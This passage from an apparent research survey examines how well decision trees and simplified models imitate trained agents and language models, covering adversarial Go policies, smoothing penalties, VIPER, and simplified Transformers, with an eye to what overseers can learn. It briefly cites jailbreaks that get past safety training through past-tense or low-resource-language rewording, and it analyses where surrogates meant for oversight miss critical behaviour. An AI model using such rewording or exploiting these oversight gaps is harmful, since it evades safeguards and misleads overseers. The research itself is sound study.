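Every input the model uses therefore gives the attacker more influence. If an input is of little use for predicting the right answer, this harm outweighs its benefit, so adversarial training pushes its weight toward zero. *Concise Explanations* also proves that, for such models, ordinary training with a penalty on unstable explanations is equivalent to adversarial training. In October 2026, researchers were still trying to explain the effect in deep networks, for instance in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026).

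These results concern local explanations, which cover single decisions. A policy may have no short explanation as a whole even if each of its decisions has one. Suppose a policy observes 1,034 yes-or-no facts. Ten of them determine which of the other 1,024 the policy checks, and it acts if the answer is yes. Eleven facts are enough to explain any single decision, but a decision tree that matches the policy exactly needs more than a thousand leaves, because it must split on every fact somewhere.

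### Strong Go programs that remained beatable

An agent can get better at its task without becoming robust. Go programs are the best-known example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against it, although they were poor players by ordinary standards. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

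Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of positions where it failed, trained it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

An agent's success against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence that it is robust. These failures happen in positions that ordinary games rarely reach, so a surrogate with high fidelity on ordinary games could miss them. They differ from the kind of brittleness in which slight changes of input flip an agent's actions. Neither study fitted surrogates, so neither shows whether the programs' weaknesses make the programs harder to imitate.

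### Penalties that make policies smoother

Robotics researchers have a practical reason to reduce brittleness. Trained policies often send rapidly oscillating signals to a robot's motors, which wastes power and wears out the hardware. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a remedy called CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. It subtracts two penalties from the objective J that training normally maximises:

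J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

Here s_{t+1} is the state that follows s_t, and s̄ is a random state close to s_t. The temporal penalty discourages changing action from one step to the next, and the spatial penalty discourages taking different actions in similar states. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the two penalties.

To measure smoothness, Mysore and colleagues split an agent's sequence of actions into frequencies and averaged them, giving more weight to those with larger amplitudes. A lower score means smoother control. They tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with four learning algorithms, and it lowered the average score in all 16 combinations. Average reward fell slightly for three of the four algorithms on a pendulum swing-up task, but rose for all four on a task with a four-legged "ant". On a real drone, CAPS policies drew 4.9 amps on average, compared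 with 22.9 for an earlier neural network controller. The CAPS policies followed the pilot's commands less accurately, with an average error of 9.3 degrees per second instead of 5.2.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) instead penalise the worst case. Their method, SR²L, searches near each state for the point where the policy's action differs most, then penalises that difference. This makes its penalty closer to ε-robustness, whereas CAPS's spatial penalty is closer to a flip rate. On four simulated tasks, SR²L policies earned more reward on average than policies trained without the penalty. In two of the tasks, Shen and colleagues also added random or adversarial errors to the observations, and the SR²L policies lost reward more slowly. But they didn't measure how smooth the policies were, as Mysore and colleagues note.

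That omission matters because a smoothness penalty may not produce a smooth policy. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) tested an established penalty called L2C2 on the ant task. It had only a slight effect at any strength, partly because it averaged over all states and so left the least smooth ones largely uncorrected. Their redesigned version prioritizes those states and does smooth the policy, but on this task more smoothing also meant less reward. On a real four-legged robot, the new penalty made walking smoother and more energy-efficient, with no significant loss of accuracy in following commands.

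*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses only a temporal penalty and strengthens it gradually, so the agent can learn the task before it has to act smoothly. On five simulated tasks with two learning algorithms, this lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by 63% on average without reducing reward.

Ahn and colleagues also prove that a temporal penalty has a spatial effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls their actions toward the action taken there, and so toward each other. For a random next state and two independently drawn states that could have preceded it, the expected squared difference between the two preceding states' actions is at most twice that between consecutive actions. This makes the policy less sensitive to small input changes if nearby states tend to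 lead to the same next states. In their noise tests, their policies were about as insensitive as several that had an explicit spatial penalty.

### Smoother policies and simpler ones

None of these studies tested whether a simple model can imitate the smoothed policy. A toy problem from Mysore and colleagues suggests that smoothing could even make imitation harder. The agent observes the gap s between its position and a target and chooses how far to move. The ideal action is a = s, which closes the gap in one step. Ordinary training produced a nearly two-valued policy that made a large move in one direction or the other depending on the sign of the gap, so the agent kept oscillating around the target. Training with CAPS produced a policy much closer to the ideal straight line, a = s.

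However, a tree with one split can reproduce the two-valued policy, even though that policy is brittle. A tree with a constant action in each leaf needs ten leaves to stay within 0.1 of the straight line for gaps between −1 and 1. Smoothing therefore makes this policy harder to describe with an ordinary tree but easier to describe with a linear formula.

Smoothing may not reduce the number of linear regions in a network either. Many policy networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and follows one linear formula in each. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the density of these regions along the paths that trained policies follow depends mainly on the number of neurons and increases only moderately during training.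 The number of regions therefore reflects a network's size more than the behaviour it has learned. Neighbouring regions can also have almost identical formulas, so a smooth policy might have as many regions as a brittle one and still be much easier to approximate.

Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, combine smoothness with a simpler form. They train simulated bodies to imitate recorded movements and penalise the rates at which each action changes with each number that describes the body's state. At every moment t of the recording, their policy follows a linear formula,

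a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + â_t

where s_t is the state of the body, â_t gives the recorded joint angles, and the matrix K_t and vector k_t depend only on the recording. This restricted policy learned to walk, do backflips and perform parkour about as well as ordinary networks. In a table-tennis footwork drill, 27% of the energy in an unpenalised network's control signal was above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human control. For the linear policy, the share was 1.3%.

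Xie and colleagues suggest that such policies may be easier to explain, but they are still far from readable. The simulated human has 28 joints, and the policy observes an angle and a velocity for each, so every matrix has at least 28 × 56 = 1,568 entries. At 30 matrices per second, the 15-second footwork drill requires more than 700,000 numbers. Xie and colleagues also note that the linear regions of ordinary ReLU networks are usually too small to be useful without some form of regularisation, and they leave training policies with larger regions to future work.

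### The missing smoothing experiment

A direct test of the conjecture's first claim would be to fit the same kind of tree to policies with and without smoothing and compare the trees' fidelity. No published study appears to have done this. *Cocktail* (2021) comes close. It distils a mixture of several controllers into one neural network and keeps that network's Lipschitz constant small, so that it is more robust and easier to verify. But this smooths only the distilled copy, not the original controllers.

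The missing experiment could work as follows:

1. Train agents on several tasks, with smoothness penalties that range from zero to strong.
2. Keep only agents that earn about the same return.
3. Measure each policy's flip rate under a stated amount of noise.
4. Fit trees of the same size, for example with 16, 64 or 256 leaves, to the same number of decisions from each policy.
5. Measure fidelity separately in ordinary states, critical states, and states close to a point where the action flips.

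Without the second step, the experiment might compare skilled agents with unskilled ones. Ahn and colleagues chose the smoothest setting whose average return was no lower than the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for unpenalised agents. The missing experiment also needs an upper limit on average return, because smoothing can raise returns, as in one of their ant tests, where the average rose from 1,411 to 2,973. They also matched policies by smoothness and compared their returns, which is the reverse of the comparison needed here. Under strong smoothing, agents with only a temporal penalty kept much more of their return, so that kind of penalty would leave a wider range of smoothness to study.

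The flip rate needs a separate measurement because the usual smoothness scores describe the sequence of actions, which depends on the states the agent passes through as well as on its policy. Measuring the flip rate would also show whether the penalty had worked. With the original L2C2, for example, fidelity might stay the same because the policy had barely changed. The penalty should target only smoothness, since one that directly favored easily explained policies would raise fidelity by design.

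Continuous actions create another problem, because researchers have to count any action within some tolerance as a match. Smoothing can make actions smaller, and in simulation the CAPS drone policies used less than 20% of peak motor power. If all of a policy's actions are small, a tree with a single leaf, which always outputs the same action, may fall within the tolerance most of the time. Researchers could report how much each tree improves on a single leaf, or use tasks with a short list of actions, where a flip from one action to another is clearly defined.

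A smoother agent may visit a narrower range of states, which would make it easier to imitate for reasons unrelated to its policy's shape. Testing every tree both on its own agent's states and on a shared set would separate the effect of the states visited from the effect of the policy's shape. The experiment should also include trees with a linear formula in each leaf, because of the toy problem with the straight line.

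An experiment comparing surrogate fidelity between settings would need more training runs than these studies used. If fidelity varies between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the 5% significance level requires about 36 runs per setting. Mysore and colleagues trained 11 agents per setting, and Ahn and colleagues trained ten.

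If brittleness makes policies hard to imitate, fidelity should rise as the flip rate falls, and most of the improvement should come from states where the action used to flip. If fidelity doesn't change even though the flip rate falls substantially, something else must make these policies hard to imitate. If it rises only for trees with linear leaves, the difficulty depends on the form of the surrogate. Fidelity might also rise in ordinary states but not in critical ones, where mistakes do the most harm. Smoothing would then raise average fidelity without helping an overseer in those critical states.

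## Experiments that turn trained agents into decision trees

Although the smoothing experiment is missing, researchers have fitted trees to many trained agents, usually to test whether a tree can perform the agent's task. The results show which agents a tree can replace. It is harder to tell why trees fall short for the others, because these studies rarely measure brittleness and often omit fidelity.

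### How VIPER builds a tree

Much of this work builds on VIPER, the tree-extraction algorithm of Bastani and colleagues. It needs a trained network to copy and estimates of the action values Q(s, a). It works as follows:

1. Run the network for several episodes and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Give each state a weight equal to the value of its best action minus the value of its worst.
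4. Draw a training set from all the states collected so far, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a decision tree to this set with an ordinary tree-fitting routine.
6. Run the new tree for several episodes, add the states it visits to the collection, and go back to step 2.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

Without the weights, this method is DAgger with a tree as the surrogate. A state with a weight of 100 appears in the training set about 100 times as often as a state with a weight of 1, so when the tree has few leaves, training will favor splits that give the correct action for the first state.

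When a training method produces no action values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. A state's weight then depends on the gap between the log probabilities of the most and least likely actions. This is a weaker guide to consequences, because a network can assign a very high probability to one action even when the choice hardly matters.

### A corridor where agreement picks the worse policy

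Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the worse of two policies scores higher on plain agreement. With one choice of numbers, the example is a corridor with positions from −99 to 99. The agent starts at 0 and has 300 steps. The run stops at either end, with a reward of 299.5 at the right end and none at the left. At position −98, just before the left end, the agent can also go down through a trapdoor to a reward of 300.

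The best policy walks left and takes the trapdoor. Even an agent that has wandered far to the right has time to turn back, so "left" is the best action almost everywhere. Now compare two very simple surrogates:

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Positions visited | 100 | 100 |
| Positions where it agrees with the best policy | 99 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 299.5 |

Fidelity favors the first surrogate, which makes only one mistake, but that mistake is walking past the trapdoor, so it earns nothing. The second surrogate is wrong at every position except the last and loses only half a point.

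Adding up the losses from each mistake gives the right answer. A step to the right causes no loss as long as the agent can still turn back. The final step, which ends the run, causes a loss of 0.5, while walking past the trapdoor causes a loss of 300.

VIPER's own weights are cruder than this. Each state gets one weight, the reward lost by taking the worst action there, whichever action the tree chooses. In the corridor, trying to go down where there is no trapdoor ends the run with no reward, so the worst action loses 300 in reward everywhere except at the two ends. All the mistakes then count equally, and "always left" again gets the better weighted score. This problem can't arise when there are only two actions, because the worst action is then the only wrong one.

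### Pong, cart-pole and a running cheetah

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, where the best possible score is 21. The original network played from images and always scored 21. The decision tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree that also scored 21. This tree had 769 nodes, 385 of which were leaves.

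DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, it needed 3,459 nodes, while VIPER needed only 127. Most of the leaves in the larger trees therefore capture distinctions that hardly affect the score. A policy that looks complicated when a tree has to match it everywhere can look fairly simple when the tree only has to match it where mistakes would lower the score a lot.

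On a version of cart-pole in which the cart must also move to the right, a tree with a single split kept the pole up for all 200 steps. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, VIPER's tree earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. That tree had 9,757 nodes, almost 5,000 of them leaves, which is too many for anyone to read as a whole.

All of these results are returns. Bastani and colleagues don't report how often the trees chose the same action as the networks, and a tree can match a network's return while behaving differently. In a simplified version of Pong, both the network and a 31-node tree earned the maximum reward in test games. A solver then found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree can move the paddle back and forth and miss. The network didn't fail in that case.

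### Recent results

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to agents trained on ten standard tasks, then pruned the trees. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) used decision trees to copy an agent that prevents overloads in a simulated power grid by switching equipment between connection points. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) used them to copy the policies of simulated drones that message each other while searching a grid for targets.

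Two further studies come from the same lead author. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended SILVER, a 2025 method for simple two-action tasks, to Atari games. *ReShap* changed how the surrogates get their training data and added LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently.

The table gives the main results. The numbers of inputs and actions for the ten standard tasks come from *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025). A dash means the study doesn't report the figure.

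| Study | Task | Inputs | Actions | Surrogate | Fidelity | Return: surrogate / network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringer and Tokic | CartPole | 4 | 2 choices | tree, up to 1,024 leaves | – | 488 / 500 |
| | MountainCar | 2 | 3 choices | tree, up to 340 leaves | – | −102 / −101 |
| | Acrobot | 6 | 3 choices | tree, up to 1,024 leaves | – | −86 / −84 |
| | LunarLander | 8 | 4 choices | same | – | 233 / 149 |
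| | Pendulum | 3 | 1 continuous | same | – | −207 / −174 |
| | MountainCar, continuous | 2 | 1 continuous | same | – | 94 / 94 |
| | LunarLander, continuous | 8 | 2 continuous | same | – | 236 / 262 |
| | Swimmer | 8 | 2 continuous | same | – | 355 / 355 |
| | HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 continuous | same | – | 5,023 / 8,898 |
| | Walker2d | 17 | 6 continuous | same | – | 1,815 / 3,917 |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Power grid | about 170 | 219 choices | tree, 100 leaves | 78.3% | 5,584 / 4,530 |
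| Farooq and Iqbal | Drones | 50 | 5 choices | tree, about 1,800 leaves | 97.9% | – |
| Qian and Zhao | Ms. Pac-Man | 16 | 9 choices | logistic regression | 82.9% | noticeably lower than the network |
| | Road Runner | 16 | 18 choices | tree | 54.7% | slightly higher than the network |
| *ReShap* | LunarLander | 8 | 4 choices | tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the network's |
| | LunarLander | 8 | 4 choices | logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the network's |

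Logistic regression, which appears twice, scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs and chooses the highest-scoring one.

Ringer and Tokic set the same limit of 1,024 leaves for every task, far more than an easy task needs. The MountainCar tree never grew past 340 leaves, whatever the limit. The CartPole tree kept growing up to the limit, although a much smaller tree would have been enough. Their pruning method later reduced a CartPole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of return.

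### High fidelity with low return, and the reverse

Where the table reports both fidelity and return, higher fidelity often does not come with higher return. In *ReShap*'s LunarLander experiment, the tree matched the network's actions more often than the logistic regression did but earned less than a quarter as much return. In Qian and Zhao's study, a surrogate with 82.9% fidelity played badly and one with 54.7% fidelity outplayed the network it was meant to copy, although the two surrogates copied different networks in different games.

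In the corridor example, a faithful surrogate can earn little reward because its few disagreements with the network may fall in critical states. The opposite result has several possible causes. One is that the network was not very good. Dmitruka and Freivalds stopped training their network before it had fully settled, and it chose its actions partly at random, whereas their tree always takes the same action in the same state. They also fitted the tree only to states in which at least one power line was above 85% of its limit, so it didn't use leaves on quiet periods. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

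Disagreements can also be harmless when several actions are about equally good. The power-grid tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of states and one of its top three in 99.9%. Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, in this case 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total. The forest matched the network in only 63.3% of states, yet its return was within 0.1% of the single tree's.

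The tree's better return does little to help an overseer understand the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled one input at a time to see which ones each model relied on. The network depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mostly on which connection points the equipment was using. This test is less reliable when inputs are correlated, as they are in a power grid. Still, someone who read the tree could easily form the wrong idea of what the network responds to. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit.

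Fidelity can be misleadingly high too. In *ReShap*, one of the three training algorithms produced agents for Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner that took the same action in every state they visited, so a surrogate with one leaf copies each of them perfectly. The power-grid agent is a milder case, because it mostly used two of its 219 actions. The tree's largest leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always predicts the more common of the two. A single-leaf tree might match the network's choices almost as often as the full tree does. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report that comparison, so the full tree's 78.3% fidelity is hard to judge.

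The low fidelity in Qian and Zhao's study may be due more to the surrogates' training data than to the policy. Their method calculates Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributes to the network's choice. It groups states with similar Shapley values, making as many groups as there are actions, and picks one state near the boundary between each pair of groups. It then runs the network on those states and fits the surrogate to the actions the network chooses. Nine actions give 36 pairs and eighteen give 153, so these surrogates were trained on at most 153 states.

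*ReShap* instead used every state the network visited in 1,000 episodes. For networks that used more than one action, its trees for the same two games earned about 99% to 103% of the network's return. The same kind of surrogate can therefore look inadequate or nearly perfect depending on how researchers collect the data.

Many researchers treat return as the main result anyway. *ReShap* calls fidelity a secondary diagnostic. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) monitored agreement while fitting a depth-seven tree to a balancing agent, but judged the tree mainly by whether it could balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive episodes. That is the right test for a tree that will replace the network, but the conjecture is about how well a tree imitates the network, so most of the published figures are only indirect evidence about it.

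### Pruning leaves that agents rarely use

Ringer and Tokic's pruning method runs into the same problem as fidelity, because some rarely used nodes are essential. The method runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, and removes a batch of the least-used ones. It measures the return after each cut. If the return has fallen too far, it splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately, repeating this until it has found the essential nodes.

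This worked better on most tasks than limiting the tree's depth or removing splits that separate the actions only slightly. An overseer who simplified a tree by deleting its least-used branches, without checking the effect on return, could remove the agent's response to an emergency.

Smaller trees sometimes had higher average returns than larger ones. On the continuous version of LunarLander, the average return fell from about 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, but rose to 206 with 32 leaves. Some of these differences may be noise, because returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of roughly 90 to 170. It is therefore risky to conclude much from a single tree size.

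### Which inputs the tree can use

Farooq and Iqbal's drone study has the highest fidelity in the table, and it also shows how much fidelity depends on the inputs a tree can split on. Each drone observes 14 numbers, such as its position and velocity. Trees of depth 15 that used only these numbers matched the network 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal then added further features in groups:

| Inputs available to the tree | Fidelity |
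|---|---|
| The 14 raw observations | 78.2% |
| Plus distances, directions and other spatial features | 89.4% |
| Plus messages from other drones | 94.7% |
| Plus progress on the task | 97.9% |

The network is the same in every row, so its brittleness can't explain the difference of almost 20 percentage points. Some of the improvement came from supplying missing information, because the network receives messages that the raw observations leave out. But the largest gain came from the spatial features, many of which restate positions in a more convenient form. A tree needs many splits to work out the distance to a target from coordinates, but only one if the distance is already an input.

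Making the trees deeper improved fidelity less and less. Fidelity was 91.2% at depth 10, 97.9% at depth 15 and 98.3% at depth 20. Going from depth 15 to depth 20 more than doubled the size of the tree, from about 1,800 splits to about 4,200. Farooq and Iqbal don't expect anyone to read the whole tree. They suggest extracting the branches that lead to likely collisions. These branches have only 8 to 15 nodes.

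Farooq and Iqbal also found that about 68% of the remaining disagreements were in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and 7% were in states where another drone was close enough to risk a collision. They don't report how common these near-collision states are, so the 7% figure doesn't show how faithful the tree is in them. If drones are that close only 2% of the time, then 7% of the disagreements is more than three times their share, and the tree is less faithful than average where a mistake could cause a crash. If they are that close 20% of the time, the tree is more faithful than average there.

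In simulation, agents using the original networks collided in about 0.2% of episodes. A probability model built from the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3%. The gap was wider for capturing all the targets, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the model.

### Linear regions in trained networks

Another way to look for complexity is to count the linear regions in the network itself. The pattern of active and inactive ReLUs identifies the region an input falls in. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan and colleagues (2022) used these patterns to count the regions that trained agents pass through. They drew a straight line between each pair of consecutive states on an agent's path and counted the region boundaries it crossed.

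Researchers trained networks of 18 shapes, with between 32 and 192 neurons, on four simulated locomotion tasks, including HalfCheetah and Swimmer. If agents needed especially intricate rules in the situations they meet most often, training should pack many small regions into that part of the input space. It did so only to a limited extent. On HalfCheetah, the number of boundaries between regions along the finished agent's path rose by about 50% during training. Paths made by taking random actions crossed boundaries at about the same density.

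Cohan and colleagues then trained new networks of the same shapes to imitate the HalfCheetah agents. The imitators earned similar returns but crossed far fewer boundaries. Cohan and colleagues suggest the difference comes from how the networks started out and the order in which they encountered new states. Two networks can therefore perform a task about equally well with very different numbers of regions, so a high count doesn't mean the behaviour needs a complicated surrogate.

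These counts don't measure brittleness either, because the agent's choice can change within a single region if the linear formula there makes one action's score overtake another's.

### Measuring readability without readers

Tree size is the usual proxy for how easy a surrogate is to understand, but it can't be used to compare different kinds of model. Testing how well people understand the models is slow and expensive. Kohler and colleagues therefore propose two measurements that need no human raters. The time a computer takes to work out one action is meant to reflect the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes is meant to reflect the effort of reading the whole policy.

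To compare policies fairly, they first "unfold" each one into plain Python, with every calculation written out. A linear policy for MountainCar, for example, becomes three weighted sums of position and velocity, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Without this step, policies of the same type took about the same time to run regardless of size, because the software hid the extra work.

Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 policies on 16 tasks. The policies included ordinary trees, trees that split on weighted sums, linear policies and small neural networks. Judged by time, ordinary trees were easier to follow than neural networks, which agrees with earlier studies of human readers. Judged by size, a small network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The results differ because computing one action uses only one path through a tree, while reading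 the whole tree means reading every path.

They then tested which features of a task best predict these measurements. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor, with 81% of the total importance for time and 36% for size. The number of actions had 1% to 2%. This is partly because every policy type except the ordinary tree uses all its inputs for each decision, so extra inputs necessarily add arithmetic. Brittleness wasn't among the seven features they tested.

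Neither measurement accounts for what the inputs mean. Qian and Zhao's surrogates use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody knows what each one stands for. A tree that splits on "feature 12" can be short and fast to run without helping an overseer understand the game. *ReShap* did test whether 50 participants could work out which action a tree would choose in four Ms. Pac-Man states. But this measures whether people can follow the tree, which they can do without learning anything about the network.

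### Why trees fall short on HalfCheetah and Walker2d

In Ringer and Tokic's results, trees fall far behind their networks on only two of the ten tasks, both simulated walkers. They keep 56% of the return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d. These tasks are difficult, which fits the idea that complex agents are hard to imitate with simple surrogates, but the results can't separate the effects of brittleness, number of inputs and number of actions. Both tasks have 17 inputs and six continuous actions, while none of the others has more than eight inputs or two continuous actions.

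Ringer and Tokic think that the limit of 1,024 leaves probably caused their tree's loss of return. A balanced tree of that size has ten splits on each path, so no path can check all 17 inputs. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree had nearly five times as many leaves and kept 96% of its network's return, but that network was much weaker, scoring 4,189 points against 8,898. If scores on the two versions of the task are comparable, Ringer and Tokic's smaller tree outscored VIPER's, 5,023 to 4,014. The percentage that a tree loses therefore depends on how good the network was as well as on how hard it is to copy.

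The form of the output may matter too. Each leaf holds one fixed force for each of the six joints, so 1,024 leaves allow at most 1,024 combinations. Four levels of force per joint would give 4,096. If the network varies its forces gradually, the tree can only approximate them in steps, so it does badly because the policy is smooth. But Seyde and colleagues found that simulated cheetahs run about as well using only full force in either direction, which takes just 64 combinations. For such a policy, the difficulty would be in reproducing the boundaries between combinations, as the conjecture predicts.

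A policy for HalfCheetah needn't be complicated in itself. Cohan and colleagues' smallest networks had 32 neurons. With a single hidden layer, a network of that size has 774 parameters, while a tree with 1,024 leaves stores 6,144 forces in addition to its splits. Every network in their main experiment earned at least 3,400 points on this task. These agents were weaker than Ringer and Tokic's, but they passed the 3,000-point threshold that Kohler and colleagues use for success.

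Continuous actions alone don't make a tree fail, since trees matched the networks on Swimmer and the continuous MountainCar. Nor does a large number of inputs, since a tree with 100 leaves was enough for a power grid with about 170 inputs, although that agent mostly used two actions.

Comparing different agents on the same task is more informative because the inputs and actions stay fixed. *ReShap* did this on LunarLander, where trees kept 82%, 55% and 46% of the return of agents trained with three different algorithms. Some difference between the agents, possibly in brittleness, affected how much return the trees kept. But the percentages are unstable when the original agent is weak, which is also how a logistic regression could reach 198% of the original agent's return.

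The drone study provides a cleaner comparison, because it reports fidelity for three kinds of agent that completed the task about equally often. Trees had 97.9% fidelity to agents that send messages from a fixed list, but only 86.3% and 84.7% to the two kinds that send continuous messages. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this gap to the messages, since a tree can split a list of codes more cleanly than a continuous signal. The agents with continuous messages might also be more brittle. Measuring the flip rate of each original network on the recorded inputs would test this.

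## Measurements on language models and language-model agents

Farooq and Iqbal's trees copied drones that each observed 14 numbers, and they matched the drones' behavior much more closely once they could split on distances instead of raw coordinates. A language model's raw input is far harder for a tree to use because it is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each one of perhaps 100,000 possibilities. A language-model agent is a program that lets such a model act, for example by running the commands it writes and giving it the results as more text.

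A shallow decision tree over tokens would be a poor surrogate for a language-model agent. Its splits would test things like whether token 57 is the word "not", and one extra word at the start of the text would shift every later token by one place. A tree of depth 20 also checks at most 20 tokens on any path, while the record of an agent's work can contain many thousands. Two commands can also do the same thing in different words, so researchers have to decide which outputs count as the same action before they can measure fidelity.

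Randomness in an agent's actions limits the fidelity of any surrogate, however complicated. Language models usually draw each token from a probability distribution, so an agent can act differently in the same situation. Suppose it deletes a file in 60% of runs, renames it in 20% and leaves it alone in 20%. A surrogate that always predicts deletion matches the agent in 60% of runs, which is the highest fidelity any surrogate can reach here. Even a perfect copy of the agent would match it only 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the time, because the two draw their actions separately.

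Language models can be brittle as well as random. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite studies in which people got around a model's safety training by asking a question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. The model answered instead of refusing, though the request meant much the same. People searched for these changes on purpose, so they are evidence about the worst case and don't show how often rewording a request flips the model's response.

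Instead of fitting a decision tree, researchers usually simplify the network's internal calculations, rebuild part of the network from features that people can label, or rely on explanations that the model itself writes.

### Simplified Transformers

Nearly all language models are Transformers, a type of network that combines information from different tokens through attention heads. A head computes one list of numbers, called a query, for the current token and another, called a key, for each token it can draw on. It then takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. To explain a head, researchers often compress its queries and keys to a few dimensions and plot them.

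In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network simplified in this way still behaves like the original on unfamiliar text. They first trained small two-layer Transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They scored the networks on closing brackets that came at least ten places after the matching opening bracket.

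The correct rule is short: close the most recent bracket that is still open. But that bracket may be ten places back or several hundred, and changing its type always changes the right answer, so a tree over raw positions would need separate branches for every place it could be.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in the second layer in three ways:

- **Dimensionality reduction** keeps only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
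- **Clustering** replaces each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- **One-hot attention** makes the head draw on the best-matching token alone.

They fitted the dimensionality reduction and the clusters to 1,000 training strings, while one-hot attention needs no data.

The original networks were perfect on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and almost perfect on new patterns. A simplified network that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns, but it often differed on new ones, even though the original still got them right. Simplifying the network by clustering gave similar results. Someone who studied either simplified version would therefore underestimate how well the original handles new patterns.

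One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model matched the original well on new patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model was slightly more accurate.

The familiar test strings were also short, at most 30 tokens, so length might have explained part of the gap. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested short and long strings with new patterns separately, and the simplified networks made errors on the short ones too.

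They traced these errors to what the compression discards. The first layer of the original network works out how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses that depth to find the matching bracket. The queries and keys prominently encode whether the depth is odd or even. The compressed version keeps this distinction but blurs finer differences between depths, which is usually good enough for familiar strings. But an eight-dimensional version performed poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

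Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer Transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, and compressed one attention head at a time. At every level of compression, the compressed networks agreed with the originals more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no clear difference to agreement, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

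The gap between Java and the other languages also depended on what the network was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, which depend mostly on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. One attention head seemed responsible for copying such names. After Friedman and colleagues reduced this head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

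These results only loosely fit the claim that simple models cannot match brittle policies. The simplified networks did worst where the right output depends on a single token far back in the text, so that changing the token changes the answer. But Friedman and colleagues didn't measure flip rates, and the bracket rule is very easy to describe in words. Their networks were small, and they simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying several together could widen the gaps.

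### Replacement models built from readable features

Compressing attention leaves the rest of the network as hard to read as before. A Transformer also has layers of artificial neurons between its attention layers, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the output of these layers using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular city or the need for a rhyme. Replacing the neurons with the features gives a replacement model.

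For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of a varied set of prompts. That is low for a surrogate that has to match an agent's behavior throughout a long task. If each token matched independently half the time, the two models would write the same ten tokens about once in a thousand attempts.

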